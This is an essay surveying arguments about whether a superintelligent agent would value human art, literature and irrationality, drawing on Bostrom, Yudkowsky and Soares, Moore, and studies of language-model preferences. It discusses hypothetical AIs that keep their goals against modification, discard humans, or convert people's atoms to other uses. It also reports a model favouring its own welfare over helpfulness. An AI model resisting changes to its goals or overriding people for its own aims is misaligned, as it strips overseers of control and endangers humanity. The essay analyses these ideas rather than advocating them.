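# Whether human irrationality, art and literature could be valuable to a superintelligent agent

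## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligent AI would be a machine far better than people at nearly every kind of mental work. None exists yet, but many of the largest AI organisations hope to build systems that match people at all such work within about a decade, and researchers already argue about what a superintelligent machine would do with humanity. Part of the argument is about whether it would have any reason to value human art and literature, or people's odd and often unpredictable behaviour.

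Some people argue that an advanced AI would keep people because they are interesting and make art. Fortune (2023) reported a version of this view from Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, who said that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". A forum post, *AI Needs Us?*, adds that people are too complicated for any model to replace them, so an AI bent on learning would have to keep real people. Opponents argue that the AI could get whatever it wanted from people some other way, with fewer resources.

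*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* states that reply most bluntly. It is an essay on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on why superintelligence would kill everyone. Its example is an AI that loves symmetry rather than art. People have left-right symmetry, and they make many symmetrical objects, such as car wheels. But the atoms in a person could be used to make something far more symmetrical, and the atoms in a city could be used to build a factory for symmetrical objects, so a love of symmetry gives the AI no reason to preserve either.

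The analogy works only if art is like symmetry in that a machine could make more of it, or better, without human help. Some writers who hope for a friendlier outcome accept that a machine could do this. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) suggests that a sentient superintelligence might covet the human capacity to fall in love, enjoy a meal or watch a sunset, because a machine without a body may be unable to reproduce the experience. But Van Belle concedes that such a machine may produce art and philosophy far beyond human reach, so the hope rests almost entirely on people themselves rather than on what they produce.

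### Agents and what they value

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the loose term "superintelligent" for a system that outperforms large, well-organised groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. In their illustration, it would do better on a problem than tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time. A program that is unbeatable at Go but can do nothing else would not qualify.

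A machine's ability alone does not determine how it would treat people. Genewein and colleagues also discuss "oracles", systems that would answer questions at a superhuman level but pursue no goals of their own, and there is little point in asking what such a system values. In this report, a *superintelligent agent* is a system that far exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task and acts to achieve its goals.

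Researchers usually model the acting part as optimisation. An *optimiser* picks whichever available action scores highest by its own goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sets out the standard version, the expected-utility maximiser. Give every possible outcome a number, its utility. For each action, multiply the utility of each outcome by the probability that the action leads there, add up the results, and take the action with the largest total. Nothing in this recipe restricts the numbers. An agent may put a world full of string quartets at the top, or a world full of gravel, and it is an optimiser either way. (Tarsney is sceptical of the common argument that any sufficiently polished agent must end up behaving like this. A real machine could turn out messier than the model.)

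Something has *final value* to an optimiser if the optimiser values it for its own sake, and *instrumental value* if the optimiser values it as a means to something else. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives tax returns as an example of instrumental value. Nobody has a drive to fill one out, but people do it to keep trouble away from the things they care about. The paper also describes a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Such a machine would keep a copy of *Hamlet* if the play helped with the counting, and delete it if the disk space helped more.

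Instrumental value lasts only until the agent finds a more efficient means to the same end, so the argument about substitutes applies most strongly to it. Final value does not depend on usefulness, but intelligence alone may not lead an agent to value human culture for its own sake. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Even final value protects human culture only partly, because an agent that loves paintings for their own sake can still paint its own.

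### Works, records and people

It matters what exactly the agent values. "Valuing human culture" could mean valuing the works, the records of the people who made them, or those people living freely.

Jane Austen's *Persuasion* came out in December 1817, five months after Austen died. An agent that values the novel needs only the text, which takes up about half a megabyte, and with Austen's death it loses only what she would have written next. An agent curious about how she wrote the book would also want her letters, the two cancelled chapters that survive in her handwriting, and ideally a detailed scan of her brain. It would regret, as scholars do, that her sister Cassandra burned many of the letters. But it too could do without Austen once it had a good enough record. An agent would have to care about Austen herself to want her to recover in the summer of 1817 and go on living as she pleased.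 It could care about her without having read her work, as a fond neighbour with no taste for novels might.

Optimistic accounts tend not to explain why an AI that valued records of people would also value living people. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another essay on If Anyone Builds It, supposes for the sake of argument that an AI cares about its own history. The AI could satisfy that interest with preserved brains, or with a file describing how people's atoms used to fit together. Valuing a product also doesn't imply caring about the creature that supplies it. Van Belle gives several examples: people have valued sharks for their fins, rhinoceroses for their horn, and sperm whales for ambergris, a waxy substance from the gut used in perfume.

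For many people, though, the worth of a work depends on who made it. In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he never wanted to frame the pictures he got from AI image generators, because he knew he could refresh the browser and get a thousand more that were equally good. A human artist, he explains, has one short life and commits to one picture, giving up the others. Genewein and colleagues similarly write that the value of art in general is subjective and depends on a shifting social system of artists, audiences, critics and institutions.

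Both observations tie works more closely to people, but neither shows that living, free people would be valuable to a superintelligent agent. A finished picture and a record proving that a mortal painted it are enough for Aaronson's taste. A living audience matters to an agent that wants its art to mean something to one, but that is already a rather human thing to want. Aaronson acknowledges that human specialness is no defence against an AI that does not care about it, and he suggests training AIs to respect creators whom nobody can copy or back up.

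### Three things people call irrational

The word "irrational" also covers several different things. Suppose a student wants to hand in essays on time but always allows two days for work that takes four. This is a *bias*, a systematic departure from the choices that would best serve the chooser's own goals. The student always underestimates the time, so anyone who has seen this happen a few times can predict the next missed deadline. A teacher who gives the same essay a B in the morning and an A after lunch, then does the reverse on another day, is randomly inconsistent. These errors have no consistent direction, so an observer can learn only how widely the grades vary.

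People who celebrate human irrationality usually have in mind passions and pastimes such as falling in love, keeping a ritual going for centuries, or spending a Sunday on a crossword. These serve no further purpose, or none that the people involved are thinking about. A decision theorist would not call them irrational, because rationality in decision theory is a matter of fit between an agent's choices and its goals. Tarsney's expected-utility maximiser can have any ranking of outcomes, including one with crosswords at the top. This idea goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. *What might superintelligences value?*, a 2015 Oxford University Press blog post, summarises Hume's view that desires, unlike beliefs, are beyond rational criticism, and quotes his line "Reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions."

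Not every philosopher accepts this. Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his pains and pleasures normally, except that he is indifferent to any that will occur on a future Tuesday. He prefers agony next Tuesday to a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, but observes that the man could still be excellent at predicting, planning and matching means to ends, so he need not be unintelligent. The same applies to someone with a much less strange preference, such as a person who gives up a career for a love affair, provided the love affair is what they want most.

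Bias and harmless passion can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Villagers who dance to bring rain have picked a poor means to their end, but villagers who do the same dance because they like dancing together have made no mistake. An observer has to find out why they are dancing before calling the dance a bias.

### What information is worth

An agent with no fondness for people might still want to know about them, and decision theory puts a number on that. The *value of information* is the expected payoff of the best action after learning something, minus the expected payoff of the best action now. Write s for the possible states of the world, e for the possible findings, a for the available actions, P for probability and U for the payoff. Then:

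value of information = Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s)

To calculate the first term, the agent works out the best action for each possible finding, then averages the expected values of those actions, weighted by how likely each finding is. The second term is the value it expects from acting straight away.

Suppose an agent has to deal with a population it has never met, which is equally likely to be trusting or suspicious. It has one plan for each case, and a plan yields 100 if it matches the population and 0 otherwise. If the agent acts now, it expects 50 from either plan. If it can first read the population's novels, and these indicate the right answer 80% of the time, it picks the matching plan and expects 80. The novels are therefore worth 80 − 50 = 30.

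Small changes to the example bring that figure down to nothing. If both plans pay 60 whatever the people are like, the agent expects 60 before reading and 60 after, and the novels are worth 0. They are also worth 0 if the agent has a third plan that pays a guaranteed 85, since an 80% signal never makes it sensible to leave the safe option. Even with only the original two plans, a second shelf of novels, independent of the first and just as reliable, adds nothing. If it agrees with the first shelf, the agent does what it was going to do anyway. If it disagrees, the odds go back to even and switching plans gains nothing. (A third shelf does help, because two can outvote one: with all three the agent expects 89.6.)

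Ignorance about people therefore gives this kind of agent a reason to study them only if what it learns could change what it does. *AI Needs Us?* relies heavily on how hard people are to predict, and one commenter offered the digits of pi as a counterexample. Finding more digits requires more computing, so by the same reasoning an AI devoted to maximal learning ought to turn people's atoms into computers.

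Free information never has negative value to an expected-utility maximiser. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof and traces its forerunners, including a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. An agent that has learned something can always ignore it and act as it would have without it, so it cannot expect to do worse by learning first. It expects to do better unless the same action would be best whatever it learned.

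Good's theorem has conditions, which Skyrms spells out in *The Value of Knowledge*. The agent must expect to revise its beliefs properly and then act on them. Looking must also not change the relevant facts. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. Anyone who experiments on people to learn how they behave when left alone has a similar problem. The theorem also depends on the theory of choice behind it. Skyrms shows that it fails for agents who rate an action by what it is evidence of, and Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that it may be false more generally.

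The condition that the information is free matters most for human culture, because a living population uses land, food and energy. In the example, the signal is worth 30 wherever it comes from. The agent would therefore do better to guess than to use resources worth 31 to get the signal from living people, but it would use an archive that supplied the signal for 1.

These calculations treat knowledge as a means to other goals. Skyrms begins by allowing that knowledge may be an end in itself. An agent with that final goal would use resources to learn facts that changed none of its other plans.

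## Whether greater intelligence would lead to valuing art for its own sake

An agent could also treat art as an end in itself. Some optimists think a sufficiently intelligent mind would do this without being programmed to, because it would see for itself that art is worth having. *The Superwisdom Thesis*, a forum post, presents one of the strongest versions of this view. It treats intelligence as a single skill of recognising patterns, so that a mind able to spot elegance in an equation will also spot it in a face or a good deed. According to the post, such a mind could not keep pursuing a worthless goal, and it would preserve humanity because it recognised humanity's value.

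An argument of this kind about art needs all four of these premises. First, some art is good regardless of anyone's tastes. Second, a superintelligent agent would know this. Third, this knowledge would motivate the agent to act. Fourth, human art would rank high enough among the good things the agent could make or keep for the agent to devote resources to it.

### Beauty that nobody sees

The philosopher G. E. Moore gave the best-known argument that beauty can be good without an admirer in "Hedonism", a chapter of his 1903 book *Principia Ethica*. He was answering Henry Sidgwick, who had written that nobody would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature if no human being could ever contemplate it. Moore asked the reader to imagine two worlds where no human being has ever lived or ever could. One has mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in the most exquisite proportions, and the other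 is a heap of filth. Moore thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, and even that people would have a duty to bring it about if they could achieve nothing better.

Even if Moore was right that beauty can have value when no one sees it, his beautiful world contains scenery and no art, so an agent that accepted his argument could act on it by creating scenery on an empty planet. It is also unclear how far the argument extends to books. A painted sunset might keep some of its beauty without viewers, but a copy of *Persuasion* in a world without readers is just marked paper. Moore also held that any real choice must take account of effects on conscious beings, and that the pursuit of beauty for its own sake should be postponed whenever some greater good is equally attainable.

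Moore himself did not hold the view for long. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), he wrote later in the same book that beauty on its own has at most little value and may have none. By 1912 he thought that everything good in itself involves some state of consciousness. He still valued the appreciation of beauty, which means noticing beautiful qualities and responding to them with the right feeling.

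Moore applied his principle of organic unities to the appreciation of beauty. Let *a* be the value of someone's admiring contemplation by itself, and *b* the value of the beautiful object by itself. When the object really exists and causes the admiration, the combination has a further value *c*, so the total is *a + b + c*. Moore thought *a* was moderate, *b* tiny or zero, and *c* significant.

On this view, masterpieces that nobody sees are worth almost nothing, so an agent that wanted to do good through art would need minds to contemplate it. Those minds would not have to be human, since a conscious machine could also contemplate art. Moore saw no separate value in creating beauty, so the artist would not have to be human either.

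Philosophers disagree about whether aesthetic value is objective. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll of philosophers, 43.5% favored objective aesthetic value and 40.6% favored subjective value. Objectivity had much more support in ethics, where 62.1% favored moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and 26.1% opposed it.

*The Superwisdom Thesis* argues that any competent mind will recognise objective value, because any competent mind will discover that hexagonal cells cover a surface with the least wall. (The post gives the saving over square cells as 15%, but for cells of equal area it is about 7%.) The geometry shows how to save wall, but it gives no one a reason to want cells. An agent could know everything about hexagons and still not care about building cells.

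### Knowing what is good and caring about it

A superintelligent agent would know what people say about art. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) repeats an observation by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini that language models already show a consistently high degree of moral understanding. Aesthetic understanding may well follow the same pattern. If there are facts about which paintings are good, an agent more intelligent than any critic is well placed to learn them.

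*Against Coercion* (2026) applies this sort of reasoning to morality, suggesting that if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that people and AIs will end up with the same moral values. It also observes that agents can break moral laws, unlike physical ones. An agent may know a moral law and break it anyway, so optimists about this convergence still need a reason to think that knowledge would change what the agent wants.

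Tim Mulgan, the philosopher who wrote the Oxford University Press post on what superintelligences might value, looks for one in Immanuel Kant. On Mulgan's account, Kantians hold that some things are worth wanting and others are not, that learning more should change what one wants, and that the desires of rational beings would converge in the end. (A reader objected under the post that Hume also lets knowledge change desires. Someone who wants a glass of gin, and learns that the glass contains petrol, stops wanting to drink it. But that person still wants gin. The quarrel with Kant is about final goals.)

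Mulgan suggests how superintelligent machines might converge on the same values. Even followers of Hume accept that every rational agent wants knowledge, because knowledge helps with everything else. A superintelligence trying to understand the universe might discover a God, a cosmic purpose or some other source of value, and the discovery might transform any rational agent that made it. Mulgan offers this only as a possibility, and warns that the values machines converged on might have no place for people. An AI designed to be friendly could realise that humans do not matter, and reluctantly set them aside. Similarly, even if all rational minds would eventually share a standard of beauty, human art such as Vermeer's paintings might not meet it.

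Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, doubts that knowing what is worthwhile would motivate a superintelligence to pursue it. Some philosophers argue that moral reasoning is part of general intelligence, so a machine better than people at every kind of reasoning would see that making paperclips is not a worthwhile aim. Peter Railton has pointed to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence that moral and other learning depend on each other. Dung is willing to grant that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world. But if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it has no motive to act on them. It can reconsider the goal, but it will normally decline to change it, because an agent with a different goal would make fewer paperclips.

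A stronger version of the optimist's case relies on strong motivational internalism, the view that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without having some motivation to do it. If there are also objective moral truths that an intelligent mind can know, it seems to follow that a superintelligence must want to act morally. Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. It doesn't rule out a machine that announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Internalists can say that the machine never made a genuine moral judgement, which, as Dung remarks, "is not comforting".

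The reply carries over to art. A machine might write faultless criticism of a Vermeer and then destroy the painting to extract the lead from its paint. An internalist about beauty could insist that the machine never truly judged the painting beautiful, but this would not change what the machine did. So internalism does not strengthen the overall argument. It makes caring a condition of knowing, which raises the standard for knowing, and intelligence alone may not be enough to meet that standard. Many internalists also hold only the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

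Van Belle, who hopes for a moral superintelligence, lists "increasing morality" among the principles it might follow. This is the idea that beings that are more sentient could have a more elevated moral sense. Van Belle gives it a low confidence rating, partly because power corrupts and partly because a machine could become very powerful without becoming more conscious.

### Competing with better art

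If an agent came to care about art because good art is objectively good, it would have a reason to want the best art available. Van Belle's concession that superintelligences may make art far beyond human reach is therefore especially damaging to this version of the argument. An agent that valued watercolours purely for their merit would immediately swap them for better ones, unlike a person who loves their grandmother's watercolours.

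The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar objection to Moore's account of personal love. The account implies that a person who loves a friend for certain good qualities should replace the friend with anyone who has slightly more of them. Most people think that someone who did this would have misunderstood love. It is less clear that the objection applies to art, since people often leave one novelist for a better one without anyone thinking it wrong.

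Existing works could survive the competition because storing them takes so few resources. An agent that valued *Persuasion* even slightly would spare half a megabyte for it. New human art, however, requires living artists, so the agent would have to rank their future work above whatever else it could do with the same resources, including making art itself. Objective merit gives it no reason to do that if its own art is better. An optimist could answer that human art has a kind of merit that no machine could match, but nothing in Moore's two worlds supports that further claim.

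### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

Dung's paperclip-maker is the kind of agent that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom argues for it from his definition of intelligence, which is roughly skill at finding means to ends. A search for the best plan can serve any goal, much as a route-finder can plan a route to any address. The few exceptions include very simple minds, which may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and intelligent minds that urgently want to be stupid, which might soon make themselves less intelligent.

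Hume's doctrine that beliefs cannot motivate without desires would support the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs, such as the belief that a painting is worth saving, can motivate people on their own, an agent could have other desires strong enough to override them. It could also become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs, or have a design so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire. Showing that sufficient intelligence guarantees a love of art requires ruling out all of these possibilities.

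In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as mathematical ideals too impractical to build and as physically possible machines. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) note in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that people sometimes believe a highly intelligent system would realise that making paperclips is dumb and turn to something more worthwhile "such as art or human happiness". They conclude that this belief is unfounded if the thesis is right.

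The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible and leaves open how likely each one is. Bostrom thinks people can sometimes predict what a superintelligent agent will want, for example from what its designers intended or because it was copied from a human brain. A machine that began as a copy of a music teacher's brain might go on loving music. Someone can therefore accept the thesis and still expect superintelligent agents to care about art, if they have some other reason to.

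Such a reason would have to come from how people actually build AI. Dung thinks current methods mostly favour independence between goals and ability. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to increase a score chosen by its designers, who can choose almost any score. Some game-playing systems have learned to circle endlessly, collecting points, when their designers wanted them to play the game. Dung leaves open whether only some scores can train an agent to solve the wide range of complex real-world problems that a superintelligence has to solve. If so, great ability would limit the choice of goals.

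Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues for a much tighter connection between intelligence and values. No agent can work through every possible consequence of every action. A game of chess with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns can go in 30⁶⁰ different ways, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, and life has far more options than chess. Animals cope because their values direct their attention to what matters. Language models cope, on Heylighen's account, because they have learned what is relevant from human writing and have acquired human values in the process. An agent that ignored all values except a single score would have too many possibilities to consider.

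This is a good argument that a real agent needs shortcuts, but it does not show that they must include human values. Chess programs face the same 10⁸⁸ games and beat every grandmaster with shortcuts that are only about chess. Heylighen also offers little to people who hope for a machine that loves art, because he thinks language models have no goals of their own. Whether a taste learned from human writing could become a lasting goal depends on training, so intelligence alone does not settle it.

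### Whether thinking well requires a sense of beauty

A separate argument that superintelligent machines might love art does not depend on value being objective. Mathematicians follow their sense of beauty towards new discoveries. Curiosity leads people to facts that turn out to be useful, and boredom pushes them to try something new. If these feelings help people think, perhaps every powerful mind would need something like them, and a mind with a sense of beauty and an appetite for novelty might well enjoy art.

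Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* (If Anyone Builds It) that human curiosity combines an impulse to investigate, pleasure in finding out, and approval of that pleasure. They argue that only the investigating helps an agent predict and steer the world, and that an agent can decide what to investigate by estimating the value of information. It could therefore learn without delighting in discovery.

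An agent could apply this kind of calculation even to discoveries that seem to escape it, such as when a person pokes at an odd patch of soil for no particular reason and finds buried treasure. If the agent noticed that idle poking sometimes turns up something valuable, it could adopt a policy of investigating every strange squawk from the bathroom and looking at discoloured soil whenever that takes little effort. It could then adjust the policy as results come in. Yudkowsky and Soares add that human curiosity does not work especially well. For a long time people were content to explain lightning by an angry Thor, and students still find the correct explanation dull, although it is far more useful.

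An agent without curiosity might not want to acquire it, even if it understood how enjoyable curiosity is. The essay describes an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. This AI correctly predicts that if it rebuilt itself to seek happiness, it would be happy and would never want to change back. But its happy successor would spend some resources on being happy, leaving fewer for cubes. The AI chooses whatever leads to the most cubes, so it stays as it is. For the same reason, people would refuse a pill that made them care about titanium cubes above everything else, even if they knew they would be glad afterwards that they had taken it. Similarly, the AI might understand exactly what visitors to the Sistine Chapel feel and still not want to feel it.

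Boredom gets the same treatment. The useful thing about boredom is that it makes people try alternatives, and decision theorists study how much of this is worthwhile as the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Suppose an agent is going to eat N cheesecakes. The quality of each new recipe is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent has to decide in advance to try n recipes and then stick to the best. The recipes it tries have an average quality of 1/2, and the best of them has an expected quality of n/(n + 1). Its expected total enjoyment is

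n/2 + (N − n) · n/(n + 1)

which is greatest when n is a little under √(2N). With 100 cheesecakes to eat, the agent should try 13 recipes. With a million, it should try about 1,400 and then eat the same cheesecake more than 998,000 times.

In their essay, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent that loves cheesecake and has a billion galaxies. It uses one galaxy to spend a million years trying every plausible kind of cheesecake, then turns the remaining galaxies into the tastiest kind and eats that until the end of time. It knows that a human would be bored, but it does not care. Similarly, an agent that loves pictures would search until it stopped finding better ones, then fill its galleries with copies of the best one, unless it also wanted variety for its own sake.

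The reply works best for an agent that keeps its final goals separate from its methods, combines everything it wants into one score, and has enough computing power for the calculations. People are not like that, since curiosity was useful to their ancestors and people came to value it for its own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training might do something similar to language models. They imagine an AI that likes code to use memory elegantly because that preference once helped it with some other goal. They think pure calculation is the most likely outcome but not guaranteed, and they are more confident that AIs will not care about curiosity in its human form.

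Working out exactly what a piece of information is worth can take more effort than the information would save, so an agent short of time might do better with a rough built-in attraction to new things. Heylighen's argument about shortcuts gives this some support. But training would fit such an attraction to the agent's own work, so a machine that needed to recognize promising proofs would have no obvious reason to develop an interest in sonnets.

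The titanium-cube argument also applies to any other goal an agent starts with. An AI that already loved novelty for its own sake would have the same reason to keep loving it as the cube-maker has to keep wanting cubes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI with a curiosity drive might replace that drive with something more efficient, but a footnote limits this claim to AIs that do not prefer the emotional way of doing things.

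Bostrom lists several exceptions to the rule that agents keep their goals. For example, if others can read an agent's goals and will not deal with one they distrust, the agent may benefit from adopting a final goal of honouring its commitments. Similarly, a cube-making agent surrounded by powerful machines that traded only with art lovers could in principle have good reason to become an art lover, though some of those machines would have had to love art already.

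### Whether a superintelligence would make art

A machine could be indifferent to human art and still make its own. In the 2023 essay *After Interregnum, Indra's Net*, Chakrabarti asks whether a superintelligence that replaced humanity could be a "Good Successor", one that made and enjoyed art. Chakrabarti assumes that a universe containing only computation for industry and colonisation would not be valuable, then looks for reasons why the machines themselves might want to add something.

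People's reasons for making art seem to come from their biology and social lives. Making art can help them attract mates by displaying skill, pass on their culture in lasting objects, hold a group together, and find relief. Most of these reasons apply poorly to a superintelligence. It would presumably not reproduce sexually or have a long childhood in which elders had to teach it. If there were only one, it might have nobody to address. Several machines of similar design could simulate one another, or share their source code to avoid conflict. People communicate through art partly because they cannot read each other's minds, and they enjoy its ambiguity. Machines that could inspect each other's minds would have less need for such indirect communication.

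That need might return over long distances. Chakrabarti mentions in a note that intelligences could diverge over time, particularly if they were far apart in space. A message takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star. Two machines that had developed separately for ten thousand years, with only old messages from each other, might find each other hard to understand.

Chakrabarti suggests other motives that could remain. A superintelligence might simulate the civilisation that created it, much as people visit museums or honour their ancestors. It might simulate other worlds because it followed an unusual decision theory in which its choices matter to agents it can never affect. It might expect to meet aliens eventually, and make beautiful things hoping to improve the lives of less advanced species. Or it might have some equivalent of pleasure and create things "just because".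 The essay compares this to Indra's Net, a Buddhist image in which an infinite lattice of jewels reflects the whole of creation.

Of these, only creating "just because" clearly amounts to making art for its own sake. Simulating ancestors satisfies an interest in the past, and gifts for aliens are meant to benefit the aliens. But a machine would create "just because" only if it already had a drive to create, and that drive still needs explaining.

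Chakrabarti looks for an explanation in the way old tools gain new uses through evolution. Art has served religion, stored wealth and helped philosophers to think, and it has lasted for thousands of years partly because it remained useful. A machine civilisation that had solved most of its scientific and economic problems might likewise continue to create art, though Chakrabarti stresses that all of this is uncertain. The suggestion also depends on the machines having already acquired the habit of making art. Children acquire it from adults who sing and draw, and a machine would have to get it from its designers or its training material.

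## Whether an AI trained on human culture would keep a taste for it

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of it by people and much of it about what they love and hate. To predict the end of a negative review, the model has to learn what annoyed the reviewer. At this stage it learns the tastes of both people who adore Wagner and people who can't bear him, without adopting either. Developers then train it to answer as one character, usually a helpful assistant, by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly. That character seems to have likes and dislikes. If it likes human literature, the model has inherited that taste, whether or not intelligent minds in general would share it.

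A bookseller can know which thrillers a customer will enjoy without liking thrillers. Similarly, a model can predict a taste without expressing it. It can also express a taste, for example by answering "I'd save the Titian", without giving anything up for it. The best evidence that a model values culture for its own sake comes from choices in which it gives something up for culture. Even those choices can mislead, because the model might do so to please whoever is asking.

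Training a model by rewarding good answers probably teaches it little literary taste. Developers often automate the rating with a reward model, which learns to predict which of two answers people would prefer. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested such models on 1,800 pairs of texts from eight genres of creative writing. Both texts in each pair were grammatical, factually correct and similar in length, so people had to choose on quality alone. The most common kind of reward model agreed with the human choice 52.7% of the time, and language models acting as judges agreed 53.9% of the time, where chance would be 50%. No judge could score 100%, because readers also disagree with each other about stories. But a reward model this close to chance can't teach another model much about literary quality, so any finer taste would have to come from the human writing that model was trained on.

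### What models choose to do

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made twenty models do the tasks they picked. In one experiment, the models chose between doing a set number of items and doing twice as many of the same kind. Some tasks were dull, such as alphabetizing words or converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues, one-sentence metaphors or joke expansions of acronyms. When dull and creative tasks required the same amount of text, most models chose the smaller number of items more often for the dull ones.

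This gap was wider in more capable models. Among the nine that always reason before they answer, its correlation with general ability was 0.83, partly because the more capable ones were more willing to take the longer creative task. If producing text counts as effort, a model that writes 32 metaphors when it could have stopped at 16 has chosen to make a small extra effort. Wang and colleagues treat it as effort, but only because it is the best proxy they have.

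The researchers also had each model write twenty essays on subjects of its choice. A labelling model classed 336 of the 400 essays as "contemplative", 19 as "whimsical" and 17 as "lyrical". Memory was the most common subject, and others included silence, stillness and imperfection. The researchers then created questions that would prompt this kind of writing and compared them with real questions from Quora. Nearly every model liked the reflective questions best. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite kinds of question was typically over 600 points on chess's Elo scale, which means the favourite would win about 97% of comparisons between the two.

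The meditative essay is a human genre, so the models have inherited something from human culture, but it is not obviously a love of literature. The researchers gave the models free time with a computer to run programs on and a web browser, which they could have used to look up almost any poem. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw fractals and cellular automata, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

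Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, because nobody seems to have trained the models to have them. But they had no access to models that had been through only the first stage of training, so they could not tell whether the preferences came from the text the models learned from or from the later training that made them assistants. They also did not test people, most of whom would presumably share the preference for inventing acronyms over alphabetising a list.

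A model might choose creative work because it likes the work or because it expects someone to enjoy the result. *Social Priors* (2026) can separate these motives by pairing 30 creative tasks with 30 tedious ones and varying who benefits: a user, a third party, the model itself, or nobody, because the result will go unread. If a model kept choosing to write stories that no one would read, it would look much more as if it valued writing for its own sake.

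The AI company Anthropic reports its models' task preferences in system cards, which it publishes with new models. In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says the model expressed a preference for more creative and narrative tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 did. *Task Preferences*, an outside summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, lists creative worldbuilding among that model's favourite tasks, along with high-stakes ethical dilemmas and questions about the inner life of AI. Across the models Anthropic tested, the best predictors of a task's appeal were how helpful, harmless and difficult it seemed. Creative worldbuilding is difficult and harmless, so a model might rank it highly without having any special fondness for fiction.

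Mythos 5 was unusually sceptical of its self-reports and repeatedly asked Anthropic to check them against evidence of its internal states. The forum post *fable and mythos model welfare* adds that Opus 4.8 came across very differently to different people in different circumstances. If a model's taste for human culture also varied with the conversation, it would be a poor guide to what the model wants for its own sake.

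Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview also covers how the model handles trade-offs. According to the outside summary *Claude Mythos Preview*, the model chose measures for its own welfare over a slight gain in helpfulness 83% of the time, but over a slight gain in harmlessness only 12% of the time. Tests like this roughly measure how strong a preference is. A similar test could measure how much helpfulness a model would give up to keep a novel in existence.

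### From choosing to wanting

Wang and colleagues were following up Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, who asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes. There were 500 outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and spending six hours helping an author to edit a novel. The researchers gave each outcome x a utility drawn from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

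P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If helping the novelist had a mean of 1, the kayak had a mean of 0 and both had a variance of 0.5, the model would choose the novelist about 84% of the time. A computer then searches for the means and variances that best match all the choices. A good match indicates that the model's preferences hang together.

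Larger models' preferences were more consistent. The largest models had cyclic preferences, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, less than 1% of the time. Larger models' utilities also resembled one another more, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models had read much of the same text. If so, much of what they prefer comes from that text.

One test question asked which single painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. On open-ended questions like this, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But no painting was in danger, and naming the museum's Titian took no more effort than naming anything else. The question also assumes that a painting is worth saving. A more revealing question would be whether a model would let the whole museum burn in exchange for something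 else it wanted.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They first inferred seven models' preferences about public policies and about saving lives across nationalities, religions and species. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, sometimes one near the top of its ranking and sometimes one near the bottom.

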